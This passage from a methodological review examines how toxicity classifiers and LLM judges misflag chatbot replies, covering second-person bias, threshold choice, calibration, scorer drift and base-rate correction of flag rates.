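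Some of the false positives are also open to dispute. No rater voted "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic, so the study counts Haiku's flag on it as an error, though many readers would call the comment toxic. The check on comments without a single toxic vote doesn't settle such cases, because this comment had none. But disputable labels can't explain the flag on the recommendation to read an article, or the rise in flags when an edit adds "you" to a harmless comment.

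The bias extends beyond Anthropic's models. Yue and Vance also tested five open models. They had Haiku and Sonnet rate comments from 0 to 100, then set a threshold for each of the seven models so that it flagged about as many comments as the crowd called toxic. Every model flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. Haiku had the highest ratio at 5.1, followed by Llama 3.1 8B at 5.0, while Qwen2.5 7B and Granite 3.1 8B had the lowest.

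Detoxify's ratio was 3.2, close to that of the least affected language models, and the six other classifiers in the study had ratios of 2.4 or lower. But a ratio can make a small effect look large. Detoxify flagged non-toxic comments containing "you" only 2.9 percentage points more often than other non-toxic comments, while Haiku, with the four-answer question, flagged them 16.3 points more often. The bias would therefore add far more false flags to a toxicity rate measured with Haiku.

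The bias can also create a difference in measured toxicity between two groups of texts. In the news threads, 23% of non-toxic opening comments contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of non-toxic comments six or more replies down, because people there are answering each other. Toxicity falls by 0.12 points with each level of reply according to the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's, and rewriting the pronouns removes two thirds of the difference. The same bias could distort a comparison between a chatbot that writes "your plan" and one that writes "the plan" if judges treated chatbot replies as they treat news comments.

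### No such bias in the chatbot dialogues

Second-person words may not make a scorer more likely to flag dialogue. Yue and Vance repeated the test on posts from Reddit and Gab, on Wikipedia's discussion pages, and on the full Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data, from which Dinan and colleagues had taken their 500 messages. With the toxicity question, Haiku flagged non-toxic forum comments containing "you" 11 to 28 points more often than those without it. "Non-toxic" here means that the data set's raters did not find what they were looking for, such as hate speech. In the dialogues, the difference was −0.2 points. The only sign of an effect there was that Haiku flagged turns with three or more second-person words more often than turns with none.

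This result is more relevant to chatbots than the one from the news comments, and it comes from a large sample of 78,874 turns. Yue and Vance don't test a cause, but they report that between 56% and 75% of the safe turns address the other party at every point in the dialogues. Because this share hardly changes from start to finish, the bias could not produce a false trend over the course of a conversation. The share doesn't explain why Haiku stopped reacting to the word "you", because Haiku judged each turn by itself and had no information about how common the word was in the rest of the data.

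Two untested explanations seem plausible. In small talk, "you" usually appears in friendly questions about pets or weekends, while in a comment section it often begins an objection. The labels also differ. Raters of the dialogues looked for anything unsafe and marked 39% of turns as unsafe, which probably removed many rude second-person remarks from the "safe" group before anyone counted false positives.

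If the first explanation is right, the result may not apply to the café reply, where "you" comes with an objection. The chatbots in these dialogues date from 2021 or earlier and were built to chat, not to review business plans. Neither Yue and Vance nor Dinan and colleagues report error rates for criticism separately from other safe turns. The nearest evidence on criticism is still Zhang and colleagues' test on Reddit posts about AI. The rewriting method would suit assistant replies well. Researchers could take reviews that users found fair, prepare versions with and without "you" and with and without softening, and have both people and judges label each version.

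### Missing context

A classifier that receives only the reply has no access to the user's request, and it can't always determine whom a word refers to. Sarker and colleagues conclude that a reliable detector has to identify the target of words like "stupid", because programmers often apply them to themselves.

Context can also make a reply offensive. Dinan and colleagues point out that "I agree with you!" is harmless alone but may be offensive as an answer to a hateful statement. More context should therefore lower some scores and raise others, ideally making both more accurate.

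In Yue and Vance's experiments, giving the judges the comment that a reply answered made them worse. The crowd had rated each news comment without seeing the one it answered. When Haiku was given both, the share of replies it flagged rose from 22% to 31%, and its false trend towards more toxicity deeper in a thread became steeper. The earlier comment might have been expected to help a judge recognise "you" as an ordinary part of a reply.

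People, by contrast, seem to call fewer replies toxic when they can see the earlier comment. For 9,903 of the replies, the original raters worked without that comment and called 7.2% toxic. A separate group saw it and called 1.2% of the same replies toxic. Some of the gap may be due to the groups consisting of different people. Haiku, which also saw the earlier comment, flagged 30% of these replies.

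The word "you" explains less of the error when the judge scores an exchange. Among replies where at least one of the two comments addresses someone, rewriting both in the third person removed only a quarter of Haiku's false trend. Yue and Vance conclude that the models also react to something else in these exchanges, but they don't identify it. One possibility is that the models react to two people contradicting each other.

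A judge of chatbot replies may still need the user's message, because a request for a blunt opinion changes what counts as rude. Such a request is a different kind of context from an earlier comment by another reader. But a researcher who adds the conversation to a judge's prompt can't assume that false positives will fall, and has to measure them again.

### Whether LLM judges solve the problem

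The evidence so far is mixed on whether language models produce fewer false positives than word lists, and the results differ greatly between models. It is reasonable to expect fewer, because a language model can make better use of a word's context and can follow a written definition.

The simplest way to check for false positives is to give judges text that is plainly harmless. For *RTP-LX*, de Wynter, Watts and colleagues assembled toxic prompts in 28 languages and had native speakers write a continuation for each one that was meant to be as harmless as possible. In May 2024 they had ten language models rate the texts for toxicity and seven more specific harms, such as insults and bias. They counted any rating above the lowest on a harmless continuation as a false positive. Llama Guard produced almost no false positives, while Gemma 2B produced them about 40% of the time.

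This measure is strict because even a mild rating counts, and all ten models are now old. The writers aimed for the lowest possible score on every harm, so their text doesn't test how models rate criticism. A model that gives such text a raised rating 40% of the time is unlikely to do better with the café reply.

A model with few false positives isn't necessarily a good judge of toxicity either. On the toxic prompts, Llama Guard's ratings matched people's more often than any other model's did, but it came almost last on weighted Cohen's kappa, which discounts matches that could happen by chance. A model that gives nearly every text the same rating can produce this pattern. de Wynter and colleagues also found that the models tended to give higher ratings than people did, and to choose the ends of a three-point scale where people had used the middle. All the models were better at recognising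 insults, violence and sexual content than microaggressions and bias.

The newer judges in Yue and Vance's study do no better on news comments. In the next table, Haiku, Sonnet and Qwen apply standards of toxicity that differ from the crowd's, and Detoxify again flags as many comments as the crowd does.

| Scorer | Share of comments flagged | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 22% | 19% | 65% |
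| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27% | 23% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57% | 54% | 92% |
| Detoxify | 8% | 4% | 54% |
| One human rater | 10% | 7% | 60% |

Haiku found slightly more of the toxic comments than a single rater did, at almost three times the false-positive rate. Detoxify made the fewest false flags, although it is by far the oldest of the four scorers and its makers trained this version on Wikipedia comments rather than news-site comments. The judges' excess false positives are partly due to their threshold. When Yue and Vance had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged only the top 7.5%, its false-positive rate fell to about 5%, but its recall fell to 37%, so Detoxify still matched this crowd better at that flag rate.

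Better instructions had limited success. Telling Haiku that addressing someone directly is not in itself toxic reduced the share of comments it flagged from 22.2% to 20.4%, but the false trend with depth grew. Eight worked examples improved Haiku's agreement with the crowd a little, from a kappa of 0.25 to 0.27, but also made the trend worse. Extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, worsened the trend too and raised the share of flagged comments to 24%. The prompt itself used "you" when it defined a toxic comment as one "likely to make you leave a discussion", so Yue and Vance tried a version without the second person, which made no clear difference.

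Asking a narrower question helped more. On the Wikipedia discussion pages, Yue and Vance asked Haiku whether a comment contained a personal attack, specifying that disagreement and criticism of edits or arguments don't count. Among comments without personal attacks, Haiku then flagged those that said "you" 7.8 points more often than those that didn't, compared with 16.5 points under the general toxicity question. On Reddit, a similar question about abuse, which also exempted criticism of ideas, cut the difference from 11.3 points to 5.4. The reductions can't be attributed entirely to the exemption, because personal attacks and abuse are narrower categories than toxicity and these questions lead to fewer flags overall. A researcher who mainly wants to find insults would still benefit from asking about them specifically.

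The judges' verdicts are repeatable. When Haiku and Sonnet labelled the sample of 60,668 comments again in a later batch with the same settings, Haiku's verdict changed on 2.4% of the comments and Sonnet's on 2.5%. Changes in the question's wording mattered somewhat more. In one run, Haiku flagged 22.5% of comments with the four-answer question, 20.6% with a yes-or-no question, and 20.1% when the answers ran from "not toxic" upwards. The choice of model mattered most, as the 57% for Qwen shows.

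Even a 2.4% change between runs is large if the behaviour occurs once in a thousand replies, though a set of polite replies would probably contain fewer borderline cases than a comment section. Errors that repeat across runs are more important. Haiku's kappa was 0.93 between its two runs but about 0.25 with the crowd. The judge mostly repeats its mistakes, so a majority vote over several runs would remove very few of them.

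## How a threshold is chosen, and where 0.1 comes from

When a scorer returns a number, the researcher must decide how high a score counts as toxic, whereas an LLM judge that answers "toxic" or "not toxic" has a cut-off built in. Researchers have used thresholds from about 0.04 to 0.9, often with little explanation, so the café reply could count as toxic in one study and not in another.

### The history of 0.1

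In research on chatbot conversations, the threshold of 0.1 goes back at least to *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which collected about a million conversations with ChatGPT by offering free access to people who agreed to have their logs published. *WILDCHAT* ran Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation endpoint on both the users' messages and the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's endpoint returns its own verdict, but Detoxify needs a threshold, which was set at 0.1 "based on initial experiments", according to a footnote. The paper doesn't describe those experiments. At 0.1, Detoxify flagged roughly as much text as OpenAI's endpoint did, which may have been the aim.

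The two tools often flagged different text. Among chatbot turns, Detoxify flagged 3.91% and OpenAI's endpoint flagged 5.18%, but only 2.50% were flagged by both. OpenAI's endpoint therefore did not flag more than a third of the turns that Detoxify flagged. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one tool had flagged, found that most were toxic, and concluded that using several tools finds more of the toxic content.

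This hand check is the main evidence for 0.1, and it is limited. Zhao and colleagues give no counts and don't say whether they read users' messages, chatbot replies or both. Detoxify alone flagged 1.41% of the chatbot turns, or about 37,000 replies. If "most" meant six in ten, about 15,000 of those flags would be wrong.

The content was also unusual, because OpenAI's endpoint labelled 88.51% of the toxic user turns sexual. Users didn't have to register, and 211 of them sent the same prompt a total of 3,903 times. It was copied from the internet and written to make a chatbot drop its rules and produce explicit stories. Flags on explicit stories are easy for a reader to confirm, so a good result on them is little evidence about flags on harsh reviews. The two tools found similar amounts of sexual content, 4.81% for Detoxify and 5.93% for OpenAI's endpoint. They disagreed most about the category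 closest to criticism, where Detoxify labelled 2.80% of the text insulting and OpenAI's endpoint labelled only 0.70% harassment.

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) took the threshold from WildChat. It collected 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbot platforms had shared through public links, and ran the same two tools on them.

| Chatbot turns | Detoxify at 0.1 | OpenAI's endpoint |
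|---|---|---|
| WildChat, all | 3.91% | 5.18% |
| ShareChat, all | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 3.7% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 6.4% | 3.1% |

Detoxify flags Claude's replies as toxic more than four times as often as ChatGPT's, while OpenAI's classifier flags the two at almost equal rates and ranks Grok the worst of the five platforms. The Claude sample has only 946 conversations, so a small number of them could account for much of its 6.4% rate. Yan and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they warn that Claude's rates are less certain. The table doesn't show whether Detoxify's flags on Claude came from insults, explicit stories or blunt reviews, so anyone ranking the platforms by toxicity would have to read the flagged replies first.

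### The same number on different scorers

A threshold of 0.1 can be strict on one scorer and moderate on another. Perspective gave a mean toxicity score of 0.0597 to *AugESC* (2022), a collection of generated conversations in which one party gives the other emotional support, and 0.0613 to the older collection it extends. One 2026 experiment with Detoxify reportedly had mean scores near 0.003. The threshold is less than twice the Perspective means and more than thirty times the Detoxify means.

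The means also limit the share of texts that can reach the threshold. Scores can't be negative, so if the mean is 0.06, at most 60% of texts can score 0.1 or more, because a larger share would push the mean above 0.06. If the mean is 0.003, the limit is 3%. The true shares are probably well below these limits. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, and some of the gap may come from what people and models wrote. But the test sentences by Piedras and colleagues support the same conclusion. Perspective gave their neutral sentences an average score of 0.10, so a threshold of 0.1 on that scorer would probably flag many sentences that nobody objects to.

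Researchers don't agree on a threshold for Detoxify either. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of public exchanges with the chatbot Grok on social media, uses 0.9 for toxicity and cites recommendations from Unitary, Detoxify's maker. It uses lower thresholds for obscene text (0.6) and sexually explicit text (0.66). A reply with a toxicity score of 0.5 would therefore count as toxic in ShareChat but not in *@GrokSet*, and a difference between their toxicity rates would mostly reflect the different thresholds.

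### The conventional 0.5 and 0.7

Researchers who use Perspective have usually chosen a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, labels a model's text unsafe when it scores above 0.5. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) applies the same threshold to 10,845 Reddit comments, "following prior work".

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) give two reasons for 0.5 in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*. The first is that verdicts at this threshold agree with human raters 88% of the time, a figure they take from the 2020 paper on RealToxicityPrompts. But agreement is a weak measure when toxicity is rare. If raters judge 10 of 1,000 replies toxic, a scorer that never flags anything agrees with them 99% of the time.

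Their other reason is that Jigsaw calibrates Perspective's scores with isotonic regression. This method uses labelled texts to fit a curve that never falls, from the model's raw output to the share of texts at each level that are toxic. A score above 0.5 should then mean that a text is more likely toxic than not. But if Hartmann and colleagues are right that half the texts Jigsaw used for this step were toxic, this holds only for collections with the same mixture.

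Perspective recommended the threshold of 0.7 on its website. *Toxicity Begets Toxicity* (2025) tested it on transcripts of political podcasts. Two annotators read 100 randomly chosen passages that had scored above 0.7 and found 86 toxic, vulgar or attacking. With a sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be between 78% and 92%.

Checking flagged passages can't reveal how many toxic passages the scorer missed. *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested Perspective on messages that people had typed to Vicuna, an open chatbot. At a threshold of 0.7, 91% of Perspective's flags were correct, but it flagged only 2.7% of the toxic messages. Many of those it missed were probably requests or instructions to produce something offensive, worded inoffensively.

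### Fitting a threshold to labelled text

With a sample of labelled replies from the dialogue being studied, a researcher can try many thresholds and keep the one that performs best. Which one that is depends on how performance is measured. In the invented table in the first section, for example, 100 of the 1,000 replies are toxic. The scorer flags 125 replies, 80 of them correctly, for a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

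Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, is recall minus the false-positive rate, here 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Suppose the researcher lowers the threshold just enough to flag one more reply, which has probability *p* of being toxic. On average, this adds *p*/100 to recall and (1 − *p*)/900 to the false-positive rate. J rises if the first amount is larger, which happens when *p* is above 0.1, the toxicity rate of the sample. In general, if scores are true probabilities, J is highest when the threshold equals the toxicity rate. For a chatbot that gives one toxic reply in a thousand, that threshold would be 0.001.

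F1 combines precision and recall into one number. It is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all toxic texts, which is 160/225, or 0.71, in the table. Flagging one more text that has probability *p* of being toxic adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if *p* is more than half the current F1. The best threshold for F1 is therefore half of the highest F1 that the scorer can reach. If 0.71 were the highest value here, the threshold would be 0.36, compared with 0.1 for Youden's J on the same replies. A threshold of 0.1 would maximize F1 only for a scorer whose highest F1 is 0.2.

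Both measures depend on the mixture of texts, so a threshold fitted to one collection may not suit another. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) used language models to predict which discussions on GitHub, a site for software projects, would turn toxic. Its best method reached an F1 of 0.90 at a threshold of 0.3, on a set of 159 toxic and 207 non-toxic discussions. Toxic discussions are far rarer on GitHub itself, as the paper points out, so false alarms would be a much bigger problem there.

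When missing a toxic text is the main worry, a researcher can set a target for recall and take the highest threshold that meets it. Lin and colleagues did something similar to reduce labelling. After labelling a trial set of 720 messages, they looked for a range of low Perspective scores in which at most 1% of the messages in each part were toxic. They set the upper limit at "1e-1.43", which presumably means 10 to the power of −1.43, or about 0.037. They added messages below it to the data set as non-toxic without labelling them, which cut the labelling by about 60%. In the trial, this rule missed 1 of 48 toxic messages. With so few toxic messages, the true miss rate could be as high as about 11%, but the rule still found far more of them than a threshold of 0.7 did.

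Another method is to set the threshold so that the scorer flags as many texts as people do, as Yue and Vance did with the models' ratings from 0 to 100. They broke ties at random, which matters because many comments can share a rating. The researcher has to know the toxicity rate first, so the method is useful for comparing scorers but can't measure how often a new chatbot's outputs are toxic.

A judge that answers in words needs a threshold too. For some of their prompts, Yue and Vance compared three cut-offs: "very toxic" only, "toxic" or worse, and "hard to say" or worse. They kept the one that agreed best with the crowd, measured by kappa, on a separate set of comments. This was "toxic" or worse for every prompt they tested this way.

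### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

None of these methods asks how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a wrong flag costs *c*<sub>FP</sub> and a missed toxic text costs *c*<sub>FN</sub>, in whatever unit the researcher prefers, and that a text has probability *p* of being toxic. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*<sub>FP</sub>, because the flag is wrong only if the text is harmless. Letting it pass has an expected cost of *p* *c*<sub>FN</sub>. Flagging is cheaper when

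(1 − *p*)*c*<sub>FP</sub> < *p* *c*<sub>FN</sub>, which is the same as *p* > *c*<sub>FP</sub>/(*c*<sub>FP</sub> + *c*<sub>FN</sub>).

The right threshold is the harm of a false alarm divided by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The same rule can be used to find the ratio of harms that would justify a given threshold.

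| Threshold | One miss is as bad as |
|---|---|
| 0.037 | 26 false alarms |
| 0.1 | 9 false alarms |
| 0.5 | 1 false alarm |
| 0.7 | 0.43 false alarms |
| 0.9 | 0.11 false alarms |

A ratio of nine to one could make sense for a company that screens a chatbot for young children, where a needless block does little harm and an insult could do real harm. It makes less sense for a chatbot that reviews business plans. If its filter blocks the café reply, the user may lose their savings. No data set can settle how to weigh these harms, but researchers can state the weights they used, and readers who disagree can then work out a different threshold.

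The rule needs the probability that a text is toxic under the chosen definition, but some classifiers' scores measure something else. A classifier trained to predict the share of raters who object gives 0.1 to a text that one person in ten would find toxic. If a text counts as toxic when at least three of five raters object, that text has only about a 0.9% chance of being toxic. A threshold of 0.1 on this score therefore treats one miss as being as bad as about 116 false alarms, which few people who choose 0.1 can intend.

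### When the scores are not calibrated

Scores are calibrated on a collection of texts if they match the observed frequencies there: about 10% of the texts that score 0.1 are toxic, about 30% of those that score 0.3, and so on. The threshold rule depends on calibration. Suppose that 1,000 critical replies like the café reply score around 0.15, and that missing a toxic reply is nine times as harmful as flagging a harmless one. If the scores are calibrated, about 150 of the replies are toxic. Flagging them all would then do 850 units of harm and letting them all pass would do 1,350, so flagging is right. But if the scorer overrates criticism and only 5 of the replies are toxic, flagging them all does 995 units of harm and letting them pass does 45. A researcher who applied the rule would still flag them, and would do about 22 times as much harm as by letting them pass.

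A change in how common toxicity is can have a similar effect. As the first section showed, if a scorer is calibrated on a half-toxic collection, a score of 0.8 means only about a 4% chance of toxicity in dialogue where one reply in a hundred is toxic. By the same arithmetic, a reply that scores 0.1 has only about a one in 900 chance of being toxic. A researcher who wanted to flag every reply with at least a 10% chance of being toxic would need a threshold of 0.92.

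This correction assumes that harmless replies in the dialogue get the same spread of scores as harmless texts in the calibration set. A chatbot that criticises people's work would violate this assumption, because its harmless replies would score higher. Scores on other text can instead be too low. Nearly all the toxic messages in Lin and colleagues' data scored below 0.7, far too low for the scores to be read as probabilities. They found no threshold that separated toxic from non-toxic messages well, although higher scores generally went with more toxicity.

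The remedy is to recalibrate. People label a sample of replies from each part of the score range, and the researcher uses isotonic regression or a similar method to fit a new curve from scores to the observed frequency of toxic replies. The cost rule then applies to the corrected scores. Recalibration can't improve the ranking, though. If a blunt review and a veiled insult both score 0.15, they also get the same corrected score, so no threshold can separate them.

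### Filtering, reading and reporting

Whether 0.1 is sensible also depends on what happens to the flagged text. A developer might remove it from training data, a researcher might read it, or a paper might report how much of it there is.

The argument for a low threshold when filtering training data is that text is plentiful and a missed insult stays in the data. Some dataset builders have used 0.1. Detoxify at that threshold would remove about 103,000 of WildChat's 2.6 million chatbot turns, or just under 4%. The main argument against it is that the losses aren't random. If blunt reviews exceed 0.1 more often than flattering ones do, the model will be trained on fewer examples of honest criticism, and the developer may never notice, because people rarely read what a filter discards. *AugESC* left its conversations unfiltered, partly because scorers can introduce new biases. It also described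 a suspected trade-off between lowering such "toxicity" and improving the quality of the dialogue.

A low threshold is easiest to defend when people will read the flagged outputs. A reader can dismiss the café reply in a few seconds, so a false alarm wastes only that time, while an unflagged output may never be read. Lin and colleagues used 0.7 when they tested Perspective as a classifier and 0.037 when they used it to decide what to label, and both choices were reasonable. But few teams could read 103,000 replies, so most would have to read a sample or raise the threshold. Even a very low threshold misses polite abuse that scores close to zero.

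*Toxicity Ahead* proposes different thresholds for different actions within one project. Predictions above 0.7 would alert a human moderator, while those between 0.3 and 0.7 would only prompt an automatic reminder to stay civil. The threshold for alerts is higher because too many false alerts would waste the moderators' time, while a needless reminder is only a small annoyance.

A threshold of 0.1 is much harder to justify for reporting a rate. The flag rate at 0.1 is a reasonable rough ceiling, at least for the kinds of abuse that the scorer can detect, because a low threshold misses less and the toxicity rate is probably lower than the flag rate. But it is a poor estimate of the toxicity rate because it includes every harsh but fair review that scores above 0.1. A chatbot that points out flaws in users' plans would look more toxic than one that flatters them, and a developer could improve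 the figure by making the chatbot less honest. Raising the threshold to 0.7 reduces false alarms but increases misses, so the flag rate still doesn't match the toxicity rate unless the two errors cancel out by luck or someone has labelled enough replies to find the threshold at which they do.

### How much the threshold can matter

A researcher who reports a flag rate can at least show how it changes with the threshold. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for Detoxify. Its method goes through a model's most probable replies to a prompt and calculates bounds on the total probability of a toxic reply. A prompt counts as risky if this probability is provably above a set level, 10% in the main experiments. The table shows how many of 318 prompts were risky at each Detoxify threshold.

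| Model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the number of prompts found risky by 17% for Llama and by 10% or less for the other models that had any. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the choice of threshold doesn't change which models look risky. The zeros for Qwen3-4B mean only that the method could not prove any prompt risky within its computing budget.

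The stability probably depends largely on how the test was designed. All the prompts came from an extremely toxic set, and each followed an instruction that encouraged the model to be offensive. Replies to such prompts tend to be either obviously abusive or refusals, so few should have scores in the middle. The test also counts risky prompts rather than toxic replies, and a prompt with a 60% chance of a toxic reply still counts as risky if a stricter threshold lowers the chance to 30%. Wadhwa and colleagues did not test 0.1, and an assistant that criticises people's work could give many replies that score between 0.1 and 0.4. Repeating the sweep on ordinary dialogue would take little work, because the researcher already has the scores and only has to recount them.

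### Scores that change over time

A fixed threshold also loses its meaning if the scorer changes. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured this for Perspective in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored the unchanged text of RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web that Perspective had first scored before September 2020. Researchers use the first part of each sentence as a prompt and score what a model writes next. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way. The number of full sentences scoring 0.75 or more fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

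Such a shift can make a new method look better than it is. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, published a few months earlier by other researchers. UDDIA's main measure, the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over many prompts, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. A later paper that scored its own method in 2023 and copied UDDIA's published figure for comparison could have claimed an improvement of nearly ten points without reducing toxicity.

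Rankings also changed on HELM, a public benchmark that had scored 37 language models as it added them over several months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the models' text in April 2023, the share of toxic continuations for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Only 13 models' shares changed, but 24 models changed places because many had similar shares.

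Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their models' outputs and the date they scored them, and that anyone comparing methods rescore all the outputs at the same time. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they recommend rescoring a fixed set of texts with each addition, and rescoring every model's outputs if those scores have changed. Saglam and Kalogerias followed the main advice and reran every method in their comparison. Rescoring with Perspective will be impossible once it closes, so a published rate at a threshold of 0.5 will be comparable only with rates from the same version of the service. Detoxify avoids this problem as long as researchers report which of its models and versions they used.

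## Why most flags can be wrong when toxicity is rare

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies and people would call 100 of them toxic, a toxicity rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that the scorer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is better than any scorer's results on the news comments in the previous sections. It flags 90 of the 100 toxic replies and 1% of the 99,900 harmless ones, which makes 999 false flags. Only 8% of its 1,089 flags are right, and the flag rate of 1.09% is eleven times the toxicity rate.

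Nothing has gone wrong with the scorer. A harmless reply has only a 1% chance of a flag, but there are 999 harmless replies for every toxic one. In general,

precision = (recall × toxicity rate) / (recall × toxicity rate + false-positive rate × (1 − toxicity rate)).

*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the same formula for medical tests, where precision is called positive predictive value. The table applies the formula to the same scorer at four toxicity rates.

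| Toxicity rate | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.9% |

With this scorer, most flags are wrong once the toxicity rate falls below about 1.1%. At a toxicity rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate would have to be 0.09%, or about one harmless reply in 1,100, for half the flags to be right. On news comments, Detoxify found 54% of the toxic texts and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. At those rates, in a sample of 100,000 chatbot replies with 100 toxic ones, it would correctly flag 54 and wrongly flag about 4,000. Its error rates on chatbot replies could be quite different, lower for polite small talk and perhaps higher for harsh reviews.

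Precision measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision on another where toxicity is rarer. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) used labelled comments to find a Perspective threshold with high precision, but warns that this precision might not hold for a random sample of Reddit, because the labelled comments were deliberately chosen to include few non-toxic ones.

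The flag rate also barely changes when the chatbot becomes less toxic. If a developer halves the number of toxic replies from 100 to 50, the number of flags falls by only 4%, from 1,089 to about 1,045. If the developer instead makes the chatbot's reviews more tactful, and this lowers the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.9%, the number of flags falls by 100, more than twice as much, even though there are just as many toxic replies as before.

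### Correcting the flag rate

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they screen people for a rare disease with an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in a few lines. Every flag falls on either a toxic reply or a harmless one, so

flag rate = recall × toxicity rate + false-positive rate × (1 − toxicity rate).

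Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains the toxicity rate gives

flag rate − false-positive rate = toxicity rate × (recall − false-positive rate).

Dividing by the bracket gives the correction:

toxicity rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), or 0.1%, which is the right answer.

The denominator is Youden's J, which the previous section used to choose thresholds. If J is zero, the scorer flags toxic and harmless replies at the same rate, so its flags carry no information about the toxicity rate. If J is small, the correction becomes unstable and its interval can widen sharply, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

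The formula also works for LLM judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a calibration set of human-labelled texts and reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval.

### How a small error in the false-positive rate spoils the estimate

When toxicity is rare, the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Suppose the researcher believes the false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate is slightly lower or higher. The chatbot still writes 100 toxic replies in each row.

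| True false-positive rate | Flags | Estimated number of toxic replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 989 | −12 |
| 1.0% | 1,089 | 100 |
| 1.1% | 1,189 | 212 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the false positive rate is enough to make the estimate negative or to double it. Errors in recall matter far less. If recall is 80% and the researcher believes it is 90%, the estimate is 89 instead of 100.

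Few researchers know a classifier's false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point, which would take about 38,000 labelled harmless replies. With 1,000, a researcher would expect about ten false flags, and the 95% interval for the false-positive rate would run from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The estimated toxicity rate could then be anything from zero to about 0.7%, seven times the true value.

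Researchers often replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an automatic judge to find similar comments in different reviews of the same scientific paper, does this whenever the flag rate is below the judge's false-positive rate of 3.2%. That rate is based on three errors in 94 labelled pairs, so the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 9%. A zero produced this way means only that the flags can't be told apart from the judge's errors, and there may still be similar comments to find.

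The same study calculates its intervals by resampling the papers 10,000 times and varying the judge's error rates each time, so the intervals include the uncertainty about those rates. Older methods often leave this uncertainty out. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, and that three common alternatives treat the error rates as known exactly.

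Correction can't help if the scorer never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of output from customer-transaction agents in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the LLM judge flagged none. The corrected defect rate for that batch is zero or negative, whatever the judge's false-positive rate.

### The rates in the Reddit study

In their study of arguments about AI on Reddit, Zhang and colleagues removed deleted, empty and very short posts and had their best judge, GPT-5.4-mini, label the rest. It flagged 4.4% of 270,869 posts from four general AI communities and 30.0% of 64,776 posts from communities devoted to the conflict over AI.

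In the sample of 384 posts from the general communities, people labelled only 7 (1.8%) as toxic. The judge flagged 12, and the published error counts imply that 5 of these flags were right, a precision of 42%. In the sample from the conflict communities, 83 of its 108 flags were right, a precision of 77%. The base-rate calculation predicts a drop like this.

The judge wrongly flagged 9.0% of the non-toxic posts in the conflict communities (25 of 277) but only 1.9% in the general ones (7 of 377), probably because people in the conflict communities write more posts that are angry but not toxic. If the false-positive rate had been 9.0% in the general communities too, a larger share of the flags there would have been wrong. The next table applies the correction to each group with its own error rates.

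| Communities | Flag rate | Corrected rate | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI | 4.4% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Devoted to the conflict | 30.0% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Zhang and colleagues compare the conflict and general communities using an odds ratio. Based on the judge's flags, the odds that a post is toxic are 9.23 times as high in the conflict communities. The correction raises this ratio to 11.10, and using the human labels alone gives 20.42.

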